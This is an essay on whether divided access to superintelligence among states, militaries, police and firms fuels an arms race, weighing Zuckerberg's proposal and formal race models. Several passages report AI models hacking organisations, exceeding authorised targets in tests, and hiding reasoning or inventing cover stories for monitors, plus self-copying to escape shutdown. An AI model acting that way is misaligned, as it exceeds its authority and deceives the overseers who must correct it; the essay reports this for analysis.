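# Does divided access to superintelligence drive an arms race? Governments, militaries and police

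## What fragmented access to superintelligence means

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost all intellectual work. Nobody has built it yet. Access to it would be fragmented if several rivals had some of it, but none had all of it and they didn't all have the same. For example, the United States and China might each have a handful of companies that build AI. Each government would buy what it could from its own companies and suspect that the other side had something better. Each company would keep a model in its data centres that no outsider had seen. Planners on both sides would have to prepare for what the other might have, and would probably overestimate it. Whether this arrangement would set off a dangerous race is a practical question because several proposals would spread superintelligence widely and also give governments, armies and police the strongest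 versions.

Much of the literature abbreviates superintelligence as ASI and distinguishes it from artificial general intelligence (AGI). In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) use AGI to mean AI that would do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. They use superintelligence to mean AI far beyond that level, whose lead over humans might resemble the human lead over frogs.

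A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time, whether or not it has been released. A model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, that training has tuned. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. For example, the files for *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, a Chinese model from Moonshot AI, are on a public web page, next to a few lines of code for starting the model.

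### Grades of access

A promise to give everybody "access" can mean several things, and they differ a great deal in how much power they hand over.

Customers who use a model through a company's service have the least control over it. They send requests over the internet and the model stays on the company's machines, so the company can log the requests, refuse them or close the account. Segal warns in *The AI Balance of Power* that AI firms could cut weaker states off from models, data or computing power in a dispute over something like tax. A company can also give some customers fewer of a model's abilities than others. At the start of September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would soon release its Astra model broadly, but that only trusted testers would at first get its most powerful cybersecurity abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of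 IPOs* (2026).

Early use before release is worth more, for as long as it lasts. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, to just over 40 organisations and withheld it from the public, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). The early period can be very short. In the launch announcement for *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI promised the model to a limited set of organisations on the first day and to paying users within days.

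Whoever holds the weights no longer needs the company's permission. The holder can retrain the model, strip out its refusals and keep it for good, since the developer has no way of recalling a file. This grade is politically contested. OpenAI and Anthropic have both warned Washington about powerful open-weight models, while researchers and startups answer that broad access is essential for competition and science, as Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described. (The two companies sell closed models, so they stand to gain from the warning.)

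Even when a developer publishes a model's weights, the public may not get the same capabilities the developer has. Moonshot first sold Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own service and promised to publish the weights in early November (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Before publishing them, it measured and then reduced the model's ability to write working exploits (programs that break into other software through a flaw). Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls Moonshot's frank account of this unusual for a model launch. A version without the reduction must have existed, and if it still exists, Moonshot has it.

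Access also depends on computing power, which determines how many copies of a model its holder can run and whether the holder can train the next one. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters. Its files take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 when compressed, and a single machine with consumer graphics cards almost certainly can't run them, according to 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. A hobbyist and an army can download the same files, but only the army can run enough copies to serve as a workforce. For superintelligence this might matter more than anything else, since Rendall and colleagues point out that AI systems that can be copied could come to outnumber people as well as outthink them. Computing power is also very unevenly spread. According to Segal, the United States had about 75 percent of the world's capacity in clusters of AI chips as of May 2025,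 and China had 15 percent.

### One holder, several, or everyone

In principle, access to superintelligence could follow three patterns. In the first, only one state or company has it. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, take seriously the chance that the United States gets there well before other countries, because a small early lead in AI could compound into a large one. In the second, everyone has the same access, the ideal expressed in the title of Meta head Mark Zuckerberg's August 2026 essay, *The Future Is for Everyone*. Strictly equal access would require everyone to get the same model on the same day, with the same computing power to run it. Publishing a model's weights comes closest, but it doesn't change who has the computing power. The third pattern, fragmented access, covers the wide range of cases between these two.

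All three patterns can exist at once, at different grades of access. In late 2026 a student with a subscription can use a frontier model through a service, much as a bank or a ministry can. A few companies hold the weights of the best models. An unreleased model may have only one holder. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic disclosed an internal "Model 2", apparently stronger than its Mythos model, which it had no plan to release. AI can therefore be widely available while a few firms have a monopoly on the best models.

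One division in access is between companies and governments. Public money drove nuclear physics, space exploration and the internet, but Segal compares some $3.3 billion of US federal spending on non-defence AI research in fiscal 2025 with more than $109 billion of private American investment in AI in 2024. Governments are therefore customers, and suppliers can set conditions. Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) recounted that the Defense Department cut its use of Anthropic's model, Claude, and labelled the company a supply chain risk, and that within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply classified networks. At the time, Claude was supporting American military operations in Iran.

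Other countries may not see this break. Patell and Guest recall that when AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, reached superhuman strength at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers took it as a sign of what the American state could do. If they keep interpreting companies' achievements this way, they will see three quarrelling companies in California as one American arsenal.

Most writing on an AI race focuses on the divide between the United States and China. A less discussed divide is between each power's friends and everybody else. The European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea hope to master some part of the supply chain, such as chips or energy, so that they depend less on Washington and Beijing. Segal doubts that they can. If advanced AI speeds up AI development, they may never catch up, and they will have only the access that a stronger country's firms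 allow them and the model weights that others choose to publish.

Within a country, fragmented access separates the armed services and police from citizens. This division is different in kind because the armed services and police can lawfully use force against citizens. Critics of OpenAI's agreement with the Defense Department observed that it left broad room for military use, including surveillance of American citizens. Those citizens may subscribe to a version of the same model, but a subscription does little to offset the state's power.

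### What the rivals fear

An arms race is competition in which each side builds up because the other does, as Britain and Germany did with battleships before 1914. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes how two states that would both rather pause together than race together may race anyway, because each is afraid of pausing alone. Whether the United States and China are in such a race now is less clear than American speeches suggest. In 2024, a US congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to get to AGI first, but Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not so far appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

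A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe, so the other responds in kind. This can happen even if neither state has bad intentions. Suppose a state uses AI to build an impenetrable missile defence, wanting only to protect its cities. Its rival's nuclear weapons would no longer deter it, so the rival would have to respond.

A decisive advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals. An AI might give its owner one by locating every enemy missile submarine and mobile launcher, so that the owner could destroy them all at once. Patell and Guest use a stricter definition, under which the holder must also be able to keep its position indefinitely, and they think it "not at all clear" that AI can make this possible. The holder would have to reduce the expected damage from retaliation below a disastrous level, and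 many difficult technical conditions would have to hold at once. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could work even against a superintelligence. That is a good reason to doubt the advantage, but a government that believes its rival will gain one may still act on that belief.

Such beliefs come more easily with AI than they did with battleships, which could not help design their successors. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) sets out how an early lead in AI could help whoever holds it develop still better AI faster, and could bring advantages in other technologies too.

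Loss of control means that AI systems pursue their own aims and people can no longer correct or stop them. For example, a system might spread copies of itself across the internet, so that switching off the original achieves nothing. This would harm the winner of the race along with everyone else. Current models show related problems on a small scale. After unreleased models hacked the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a model will overstep its instructions when given a difficult or impossible task. In OpenAI's published figures, GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48 percent of the time, and the newer GPT-6 Astra never did. The improvement is real, but it comes from one test by the developer, and newer unreleased models may behave worse. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*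 (Mills, 2026) reports insiders' accounts that some of the most advanced unreleased models have hidden their reasoning or invented a cover story for the people monitoring them.

### Who holds what in December 2026

The strongest models on public sale come from three American companies. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), by the model-testing firm Artificial Analysis, ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second in mid-November. Google was the next-highest company, with Gemini 4 Carbon.

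China leads the US in open-weight models, while the US leads in closed ones. The best open-weight model is China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) places about three months behind the best closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, trails Kimi. The previous open-weight leaders, DeepSeek and GLM, are also Chinese.

How close the two sides appear depends on the measure used. When Artificial Analysis (2026) moved to a new version of its index in October, with more private test questions, the gap between the best closed model and Kimi widened from 3 points to 12. Rendall and colleagues remark that AI, unlike planes or missiles, is hard to count.

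Public rankings also leave out the models that would worry a rival most. More than two dozen sources told Mills that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold unreleased models far more powerful than the ones they sell, and that their staff are debating whether future frontier models should ever be released. One such model, a research version of Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a result mathematicians had sought for more than 150 years.

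AI is also speeding up the research that produces the next models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the findings of the evaluator METR, which had staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks in the autumn. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Rival governments cannot fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers go faster, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

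None of these models, including the unreleased ones, is a superintelligence, meaning a system that surpasses people in virtually every field. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported that some experts expect one as soon as 2027. Segal gives three to five years if larger models keep improving at the present rate, and notes that other researchers are more sceptical. Although many people expect superintelligence soon, the evidence about fragmented access to it has to come from weaker systems. Evidence about how companies ration access and how governments react to each other's progress should apply to superintelligence better than evidence about what a particular model can do. But even that evidence may not apply, because, as Patell and Guest point out, how a state behaves while other states can still constrain it may be a poor guide to how it will behave once AI has made it far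 more powerful than they are.

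## The proposal to give everyone superintelligence and the state more of it

In Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone* (10 August 2026), Mark Zuckerberg argues that every person should have superintelligence. He also argues that the police and the military should have more of it than any criminal, and that the United States should stay ahead of its rivals. Others hold both views, but he states them together and at length, and he runs a company that can act on them.

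### Zuckerberg's reasoning

Zuckerberg argues that because people disagree about what a good life is, a single superintelligence would have to rank some people's values above others' and so couldn't be benevolent to everyone. He therefore thinks it is a mistake to look for safety in one perfected system. He would rather prevent any system or owner from dominating the rest, much as people and institutions with competing interests check each other in a democracy. In an interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg*, he said he was "more worried about centralization" than about any of the specific risks others discuss.

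Zuckerberg supports this with thought experiments. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would have an unfair advantage in court even when they were in the wrong. If everyone had one, he argues, trials would be fairer than they are now, when one side can often afford much better representation. Similarly, a person who had the only superintelligence for cybersecurity could probably break into almost any computer system. If everyone had one, people would use it to find and repair flaws in their own systems, and all systems would be safer than today, provided that the repairs outpaced the attacks. He also argues that if only one firm had superintelligence, it would crush its competitors, but if every firm had it, the economy would be livelier.

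Criminals would have these tools too. Zuckerberg answers that free societies already deal with this problem by giving the police and the military more weapons and more intelligence than anyone else. With AI, they would have more computing power, so they would get more work out of the same models, and "in some cases" they would have more advanced models. AI companies would also give the government early access to new models through intermediate checkpoints, which are copies saved before training has finished, and would lend it engineers, so that it could repair critical systems. Zuckerberg prefers this to a fixed review before release, because a review could make the public wait.

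His policy towards other countries rests on his view that any lead will be short. He says companies copy each other's innovations within months, so even a two-month advantage is "incredibly valuable", and delaying American models by a month could put American leadership at risk. He wants the United States to keep its export controls on advanced chips, which slow foreign labs, and to build power stations and data centres faster. He also wants American open-weight models, which he calls open source, to be the best in the world. On the day the essay was published, Axios reported, Meta was releasing the weights of a small model, Muse Glimmer, and promised to release those of a version of the larger Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks.

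### When citizens can outweigh a state that outmatches criminals

Zuckerberg doesn't list his conditions, but the proposal in Meta's essay works only if all of these hold:

- Citizens together outweigh any single institution, including their government and Meta.
- The police and the army outmatch any offender.
- The home state stays ahead of rival states.

A state can outmatch every offender and still be weaker than its citizens combined, because a gang is much smaller than the population. In a hypothetical country of a million citizens, each citizen has one unit of computing power, running the same model. The largest gang controls 500 units and the state has 50,000. The state then has a hundred times as much computing power as the gang, while the citizens together have twenty times as much as the state.

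| Invented case | Gang | State | Citizens acting together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses the same model and all citizens join in | 500 | 50,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Only 3 percent of citizens join in | 500 | 50,000 | 30,000 |
| Each unit the state has does the work of 30 | 500 | 1,500,000 | 1,000,000 |

The citizens' advantage disappears if they can't combine what they have. The state is stronger when 3 percent of them act together against an abuse of power, and they need more than 5 percent to overcome it. There is reason to doubt that they would manage this. Brandtzaeg (2026), who studies the social effects of AI at the University of Oslo, objects in *No Zuckerberg, The Future is Not Just For Individuals* that billions of assistants serving private goals don't add up to collective judgement or action. Somebody has to organise people, and an agent that makes its owner less dependent on neighbours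 and colleagues could make that harder.

Citizens would also need secure control of their units, but under Zuckerberg's plan most would be using somebody else's machines. Meta is one of five companies that own two-thirds of the world's computing power, according to *Mark Zuckerberg’s race to the bottom* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026), an article in The Argument. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has argued for decentralised AI for decades, shares Zuckerberg's stated goal but rejects most of the plan for this reason. As Shimabukuro (2026) summarises his reply, balancing power among a system's users does not balance control of the system itself. Goertzel calls the arrangement "home ownership in a company town". In the illustration, the million units would belong to a few companies. The companies could switch the units off, or the state could order them to, just when citizens wanted to use them against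 either.

Distributing superintelligence might even make the distributor stronger. Trajano and Luyt, writing for the Lowy Institute from Singapore, point out that Meta could increase its own power by expanding what its users can do. They recall that Facebook itself benefited most when it offered subsidised access in developing countries.

This weakness may be fixable. Goodman (2026), in *Zuckerberg’s AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute*, proposes requiring the owners of computing power to serve customers without discrimination, under rules like those American law has long applied to other concentrated networks and utilities. Citizens still wouldn't own the machines, but a company would find it harder to cut them off. Open weights would also help, though people would need computing power to run them.

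A difference in the quality of the models is harder to repair. If each unit of the state's model does the work of thirty ordinary ones, the state has the equivalent of 1.5 million units, which the entire population acting together can't match. That figure probably understates the problem, because more copies of a weaker model can't always make up for its lower quality. For example, a million copies of the public's model can't protect a phone if the state's model can find a way in that the public's model would never find.

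Zuckerberg would strengthen the state in very different ways. If the police had extra computing power, citizens could still outweigh them, up to a limit (a million units in the illustration). That might not be true if the police had better models, and he doesn't specify in which cases the state should have them. An early checkpoint is also a better model until the public has one as good. Zuckerberg writes that sharing checkpoints wouldn't cause an imbalance of power, but sharing them early is meant to create a temporary one.

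He does see this danger among AI companies. In Meta's essay he considers recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself and then uses those gains to improve itself further. He supposes that such a system might get a hundred times as much intelligence from each gigawatt of electricity, and so could outweigh everyone else combined while using a fraction of the world's computing power. As a remedy, he proposes that companies put enough into self-improvement to stay competitive and commit "the significant majority" of their computing power to people's own goals.

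By Zuckerberg's own figure, people would need far more than a majority of the world's computing power to outweigh a self-improving system. If the system had 10 percent and used it a hundred times as efficiently, it would have the equivalent of 1,000 percent, against 90 for everyone else. People would need more than 99 percent, unless their own agents got the same improvements. He also suggests that several companies might reach self-improvement at around the same time and check each other, but safety would then depend on the race being close.

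### Two rivals cannot both stay ahead

A gang, a state and a population can be ranked by strength, but two states can't each be stronger than the other. The rule that the home state must stay ahead therefore works for a country only if its rival doesn't follow the same rule.

To prove this, let *a* be the capability of one state's best AI, *b* the capability of the other's, and *m* the lead that each thinks it needs. The first state is satisfied if *a* ≥ *b* + *m*, and the second if *b* ≥ *a* + *m*. If both were satisfied, adding the two conditions would give *a* + *b* ≥ *a* + *b* + 2*m*, which is false whenever *m* is greater than zero. At least one state is therefore always dissatisfied, and by its own rule it must speed up or slow the other down. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that both states are at level 10 and each wants a lead of 2. The first builds up to 12, the second responds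 by building up to 14, and the first then has to reach 16. They stop only when one of them runs out of money or chips, or changes its mind about needing to lead.

Rendall and colleagues' reading of China's policy leaves open the possibility that China might be content with second place. But Zuckerberg wants the United States to take steps that "slow geopolitical rivals", and a country that can't buy the chips it wants has less reason to stay content.

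Both states could also accept a tie, since the contradiction disappears if *m* is zero. But neither could be sure it was a tie, so a cautious government will want a margin to cover whatever the other is hiding, and any margin brings the contradiction back. A tie would be much easier to accept if each side could check what the other had.

Zuckerberg accepts that taking longer over new risks may be safer if American labs get more than a few months ahead, but he thinks that even a month's delay may make things worse if their lead is short. By this reasoning, only the leader has time to be careful, and only while its lead lasts. If Chinese labs reasoned the same way, at least one side would always think it had no time to spare, and in a close race both would.

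Giving the American government early copies would add to the pressure by creating an ordinary security dilemma. Its engineers could use a checkpoint to find flaws in the software that runs the American electricity grid, and the same flaws would give them a way into any foreign grid that used that software. Officials in Beijing would know that Washington got every new American model early, but they couldn't see whether it was fixing flaws or preparing an attack.

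### What publishing the weights gives away

A rival's army can download an open-weight model as easily as anyone else. If an American company published the weights of the world's best model, the United States would no longer have a better model than China. TechRadar's *I read Mark Zuckerberg's 'The Future is for Everyone' AI manifesto* finds a "glaring contradiction" between Zuckerberg's opposition to centralisation and the special place he gives to the United States, its allies and sometimes Meta.

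Export controls are a partial answer, because the side with more chips can run more copies of the same model. By Segal's figures for 2025, the United States could run roughly five copies for every Chinese one. That advantage lasts only as long as the difference in chips. Meanwhile, Chinese researchers could retrain the model and use it to speed up their own work, including work on chips.

Publishing a model also helps a rival little if the rival already has one as good. The best open-weight model in late 2026 is Chinese, so an American company that releases a weaker one gives China very little. Zuckerberg is concerned that much of the world will use open-weight models whatever the United States does, and will build on Chinese ones if the American ones are worse. That seems a sound reason for American companies to publish at present. It becomes weaker as the published models approach the frontier,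 and it would hardly justify publishing a superintelligence that China couldn't build itself.

Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, raises a similar problem. Zuckerberg defends it on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe", and thinks American open-weight models need it to lead. The same principle would also allow Chinese labs to distill the American models they can observe.

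Meta could protect the American lead by keeping its best model to itself. But in Meta's essay, Zuckerberg says "the most dangerous scenario" is one where leading labs train powerful models and keep them to themselves. He promises to release "some" open-weight models, which for now avoids the choice between protecting the lead and sharing Meta's best model.

### Competing lawyers have a judge above them

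Superintelligent lawyers might well make trials fairer, because a court has authority over both sides. The judge throws out bad arguments, both sides have to follow the same procedure, and the state makes the loser accept the judgment. Competing businesses are also subject to laws and courts. Zuckerberg's model for the balance of power is democratic government, where a constitution imposes many of the same constraints.

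No comparable authority stands above the United States and China. The International Court of Justice can rule on disputes between states that accept its jurisdiction, but a state that wants a ruling enforced has to go to the UN Security Council, where both countries have a veto. If each had a superintelligent general instead of a superintelligent lawyer, nobody would decide which had the better case. Fear of retaliation might keep the peace, as it has probably helped to do between nuclear powers. But fear doesn't favour the side in the right, and each side has to keep making sure that the other hasn't found a way to escape retaliation.

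The analogy is incomplete even within one country. Zuckerberg would offer a free version to everyone and sell extra computing power by auction. Brandtzaeg replies that auctions allocate by purchasing power, not need, so a rich litigant could buy much more legal thinking than a poor one. Zuckerberg can't easily dismiss this, because he himself argues that the police will get more intelligence out of the same models by having more computing power. If that advantage is enough to defeat criminals, it should also be enough to win lawsuits. In a criminal trial, the prosecution would usually have the most computing power.

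### The danger of a single holder

The strongest argument for distributing superintelligence is the danger of a monopoly. If only one company or government had superintelligence, everyone else's safety would depend on the good intentions of its current and future leaders. It would also have to avoid serious mistakes, because nobody else would be strong enough to correct them. Zuckerberg observes that hoping for a benevolent absolute power has not worked out well historically. A company could also gain a monopoly without outsiders noticing if it stopped releasing its best models.

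Zuckerberg's practical evidence is the attack on Hugging Face by a closed lab's secret models. He writes in Meta's essay that the company patched vulnerabilities with widely available open models, which no lab could take away. This is only one case, but it is the kind we would expect to see if his argument is right.

Zuckerberg's critics largely accept that concentrated superintelligence is dangerous. Brandtzaeg agrees that a single centralised superintelligence would create extraordinary possibilities for authoritarian control. Casey Newton calls concentrated AI power "terrifying" in Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, one of the harshest replies to the essay. Mike Masnick's *Zuckerberg Is Right About Open, Decentralized AI* (Techdirt, 2026) endorses nearly everything the essay says about open-weight models, but Masnick doesn't believe that Zuckerberg will follow through. He holds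 Zuckerberg more responsible than anyone for turning an open web into closed silos, and notes that Zuckerberg began warning about concentrated power at about the time Meta fell behind in AI.

Newton adds that the proposals suit Meta commercially, because chip controls hold back its Chinese competitors and legal protection for distillation would let it learn from the stronger American labs' models. These are good reasons to distrust Meta's promises, but a single holder of superintelligence would be no less dangerous because of them. If Masnick is right about Facebook, the company is itself an example of the danger Zuckerberg warns against.

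However, the danger of a single holder is an argument for having several holders, not for giving superintelligence to everyone. A dozen independent companies in different countries could check one another while the public had only weaker models. The argument also applies between countries. If safety depends on a balance of power, a strong China would be a useful check on the American government, and vice versa. Zuckerberg wants a balance among American companies, but he wants no other country to match the United States. He justifies the exception by saying that the leading AI systems should encode democratic values. Many people would agree, but this means trusting the leader's values, which he refuses to do when the leader is a single company.

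### Who controls the systems

Newton's main objection in Platformer is that Zuckerberg treats AI safety as a matter of who holds the systems, when nobody yet knows how to control them reliably. (Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.) Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hacked people and organisations during routine tests of their abilities. If companies can't contain such models in a test, giving them to everybody at once multiplies the problem. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including Dawn Song, Meta's vice president of AI research, share the concern and signed a July statement asking the US government for a framework to slow development.

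Newton also finds no answer in the essay to harms that society can't learn and recover from, such as an engineered pandemic. Zuckerberg's policy on biological risk is to keep reducing it in the models, control physical materials, develop cures faster, and change the strategy if harmful examples emerge, which works if the first examples are small.

Zuckerberg responds to concerns about loss of control by arguing that the market will solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. He reasons that people won't trust an agent with sensitive tasks if it acts against their interests, so if billions of people are using personal agents, companies must have solved alignment with individuals' interests. In September he extended the argument to the whole industry, saying that competition would push companies to make their models safe (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark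 Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*).

This is not enough to support Zuckerberg's argument. Wide use shows that people trust a product, but people can trust a system that will misbehave when it gets the chance. An agent that faithfully serves its owner can also help the owner hurt other people. He allows for "legal and safety boundaries", but customers have little reason to demand them, since the people an agent harms may not be its customers.

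Yank-Jacobs expects competition to push the other way. Anthropic has pursued what it calls a "race to the top", building the best systems to the highest standards so that competitors have to match them. This strategy stops working if a strong competitor can gain ground by putting speed and scale before safeguards. Meta could not do that while it was struggling to keep up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which is how Fortune (2026) still described it in August. But in October its new model, Muse Wonder, was rated among the most capable.

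The companies are in a similar position to the two states, since Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic can't all be ahead either. Unlike the states, they have a government that could impose the same safety rules on all of them, so none would lose ground by being careful. So far they have only a statement on AI safety, which their chief executives signed at the White House in September. Yank-Jacobs calls it toothless and reports that Zuckerberg wrote it.

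## How near-equal rivals come to race and cut safety

Suppose two companies are training models of about equal strength, and each needs eight weeks of testing to be reasonably sure its model is safe to release. One finishes training three weeks before the other. If this leader does all its testing and the rival does none, the rival releases five weeks earlier. The leader can be certain of releasing first only if it tests for less than three weeks. With a ten-week lead, it could do all its testing and still release first.

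Two companies can race and cut safety without being reckless if each believes that coming second would be worse for it than the extra risk, and suspects that the other believes the same. A developer's lead is roughly the time it can spend on safety without losing, so when a rival is close, even a careful developer risks losing if it spends much time on safety.

A race also reduces safety more slowly, as *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it, so they know less about how to control models at each level of capability. Tests become less useful too. In the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's simple picture, a developer is safe as long as its models stay below the strongest level it knows how to handle. A test can show that its models are about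 to pass that level, but this helps only if the developer can stop without falling too far behind its rivals.

Supporters of racing reply that safety researchers need strong models to study, and may soon need them to do some of the research, so slowing AI down would also slow safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant that stronger models can help, but point out that some protections are political, such as laws or an agreement with a rival, and a better model doesn't make a legislature deliberate much faster. Specialists disagree about the overall effect of speed. In RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Miles Brundage argues that rapid development drives developers to cut corners, while Sarah Kreps argues that faster development could help stability.

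### A race with many teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, put the mechanism into a mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and four quantities describe their situation:

- Capability, *c*, is how good a team is at building AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, *μ*.
- Safety, *s*, is the level of precaution a team chooses, from 0 to 1. It is also the chance that the team's AI works as intended if the team wins. Otherwise there is a disaster.
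- Enmity, *e*, is how much a team minds another team's success, also from 0 to 1. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*.
- The number of teams is *n*.

The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Precautions therefore only lower a team's score, and a team that drops all of them gains one point. If *μ* is 5, differences in skill can be up to five times the most a team can gain by cutting safety. If *μ* is well below 1, cutting safety can matter more than skill.

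When every team knows every other team's capability, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second team, *Δ*. Suppose the leader chooses safety level *s*, which is also its chance of success. The second team values its own success at 1 and the leader's at 1 − *e*, so staying behind is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to it. To overtake, it must cut its own safety to just under *s* − *Δ*, so overtaking is worth about *s* − *Δ*. The second team therefore gains by overtaking if *s* − *Δ* > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *Δ*/*e*. To prevent this, the leader must keep its safety no higher than *Δ*/*e*.

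With maximum enmity and a lead of 0.5, the winner's AI has a 50 percent chance of causing a disaster. That chance rises to 90 percent with a lead of 0.1 and to 100 percent at exact parity. Halving the enmity doubles the winner's safety, up to the maximum of 1.

This bears directly on fragmented access, because adding teams brings the top two closer together. In the model, the average lead is *μ*/(*n* + 1), or a third of *μ* with two teams and a sixth with five. More teams don't always increase the danger, however. It depends on what they know about each other, as these results from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas show:

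| Chance of disaster | 2 teams | 5 teams |
|---|---|---|
| **Skill matters little, high enmity (*μ* = 1, *e* = 1)** | | |
| No team knows any capability, even its own | 50% | 80% |
| Each team knows only its own | 67% | 83% |
| Every team knows all of them | 67% | 83% |
| **Skill matters a lot, moderate enmity (*μ* = 5, *e* = 0.5)** | | |
| No team knows any capability, even its own | 0% | 0% |
| Each team knows only its own | 3.0% | 1.3% |
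| Every team knows all of them | 9.7% | 21.9% |

If teams know nothing about anyone's capability, each chooses safety *μ*/(*en*), or full safety once *μ* is at least *en*, so extra teams add risk whenever *μ* is smaller than *en*. If teams know everyone's capability, extra teams always add risk. If each team knows only its own capability, extra teams add risk when *μ* is low and reduce it when *μ* is high. With enmity at 0.5, five teams become safer than two once *μ* passes about 3.8. Extra teams can reduce risk in this case because only weak teams cut safety when they can't see their rivals' capability, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

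Knowing a rival's position is usually dangerous in this model, because a team that sees a rival close behind knows that being careful could lose it the race. Teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own, never face a higher risk than teams that know more. But when enmity and *μ* are both low, it is safer for teams to know every team's capability than only their own. For example, with two teams and both values at 0.5, the risk is 67 percent if they know both capabilities and 78 percent if each knows only its own.

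In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought that real AI research was close to total ignorance, because teams knew their resources but had no idea how hard the task was. Developers in 2026 can compare their released models on public rankings but must guess about unreleased ones, so they are somewhere between knowing only their own capabilities and knowing everyone's. The paper's model is weak grounds for advising them to hide more. Secrecy makes it harder to build trust, as the paper acknowledges, and the model leaves out agreements that teams could reach by showing each other what they have.

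The percentages shouldn't be read as forecasts either. Disaster is certain when the teams are evenly matched only because they can give up all their precautions and would accept any risk short of certainty to avoid losing. The direction of the effect is more believable. Teams take fewer precautions when the lead is smaller or when they dread losing more.

### Two states that can race or pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* models two states that each either race to superintelligence or pause. A state that pauses takes full precautions. If a racing state wins, there is a 15 percent risk in the model of catastrophe for everyone. That figure is a judgement informed by surveys of AI researchers, in which 38 to 51 percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance of disasters on that scale.

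The result depends on four other quantities. The capability gap, *Δ*, is the front-runner's lead. The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0, where losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, where losing safely is worth nothing. The harm from uncontrolled superintelligence, *C*, is measured on a scale where a safe win is worth 1, so *C* = 5 means a catastrophe is five times as bad as a win is good. The lead matters less as technological uncertainty, *σ*, rises. If both states make the same choice, the front-runner wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*Δ*/*σ*)).

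In the paper's harshest setting, *W* is 1 and *σ* is 0.1. A state that races while an equal rival pauses then raises its chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent. The appendix gives formulas from which we can compute what each choice is worth to one of two equal states:

| Choices of two equal states | Value if *C* = 1.5 | Value if *C* = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races, the rival pauses | 0.51 | 0.08 |
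| Both race | 0.20 | −0.33 |
| It pauses, the rival races | 0.00 | −0.43 |

When *C* is 1.5, each state does better by racing whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 0.20 each, although they would get 0.50 each if both paused. A state that races while its rival pauses gets 0.51, which is only 0.01 more than if both paused, but that is enough to make it race. When *C* is 5, a state that expects its rival to pause does much better by pausing too, but it still races if it expects its rival to race.

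The paper describes four possible outcomes, which it calls worlds. In "Preemption", both states race. In "Trust", either a joint pause or a joint race is stable, depending on what each state expects the other to do. In "Safe Harmony", both pause. In "Subversion", the front-runner pauses and the laggard races, hoping to overtake it. For equal states in this setting, Preemption holds while *C* is below 1.59, Trust holds between 1.59 and 8.86, and Safe Harmony holds above 8.86.

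A clear gap changes the picture. Suppose the front-runner leads by 0.2, which gives it an 88 percent chance of winning if both race or both pause:

| Cost of catastrophe, *C* | Equal states | One state leads by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 1.5 | Both race | The leader pauses, the laggard races |
| 5 | Either both pause or both race | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

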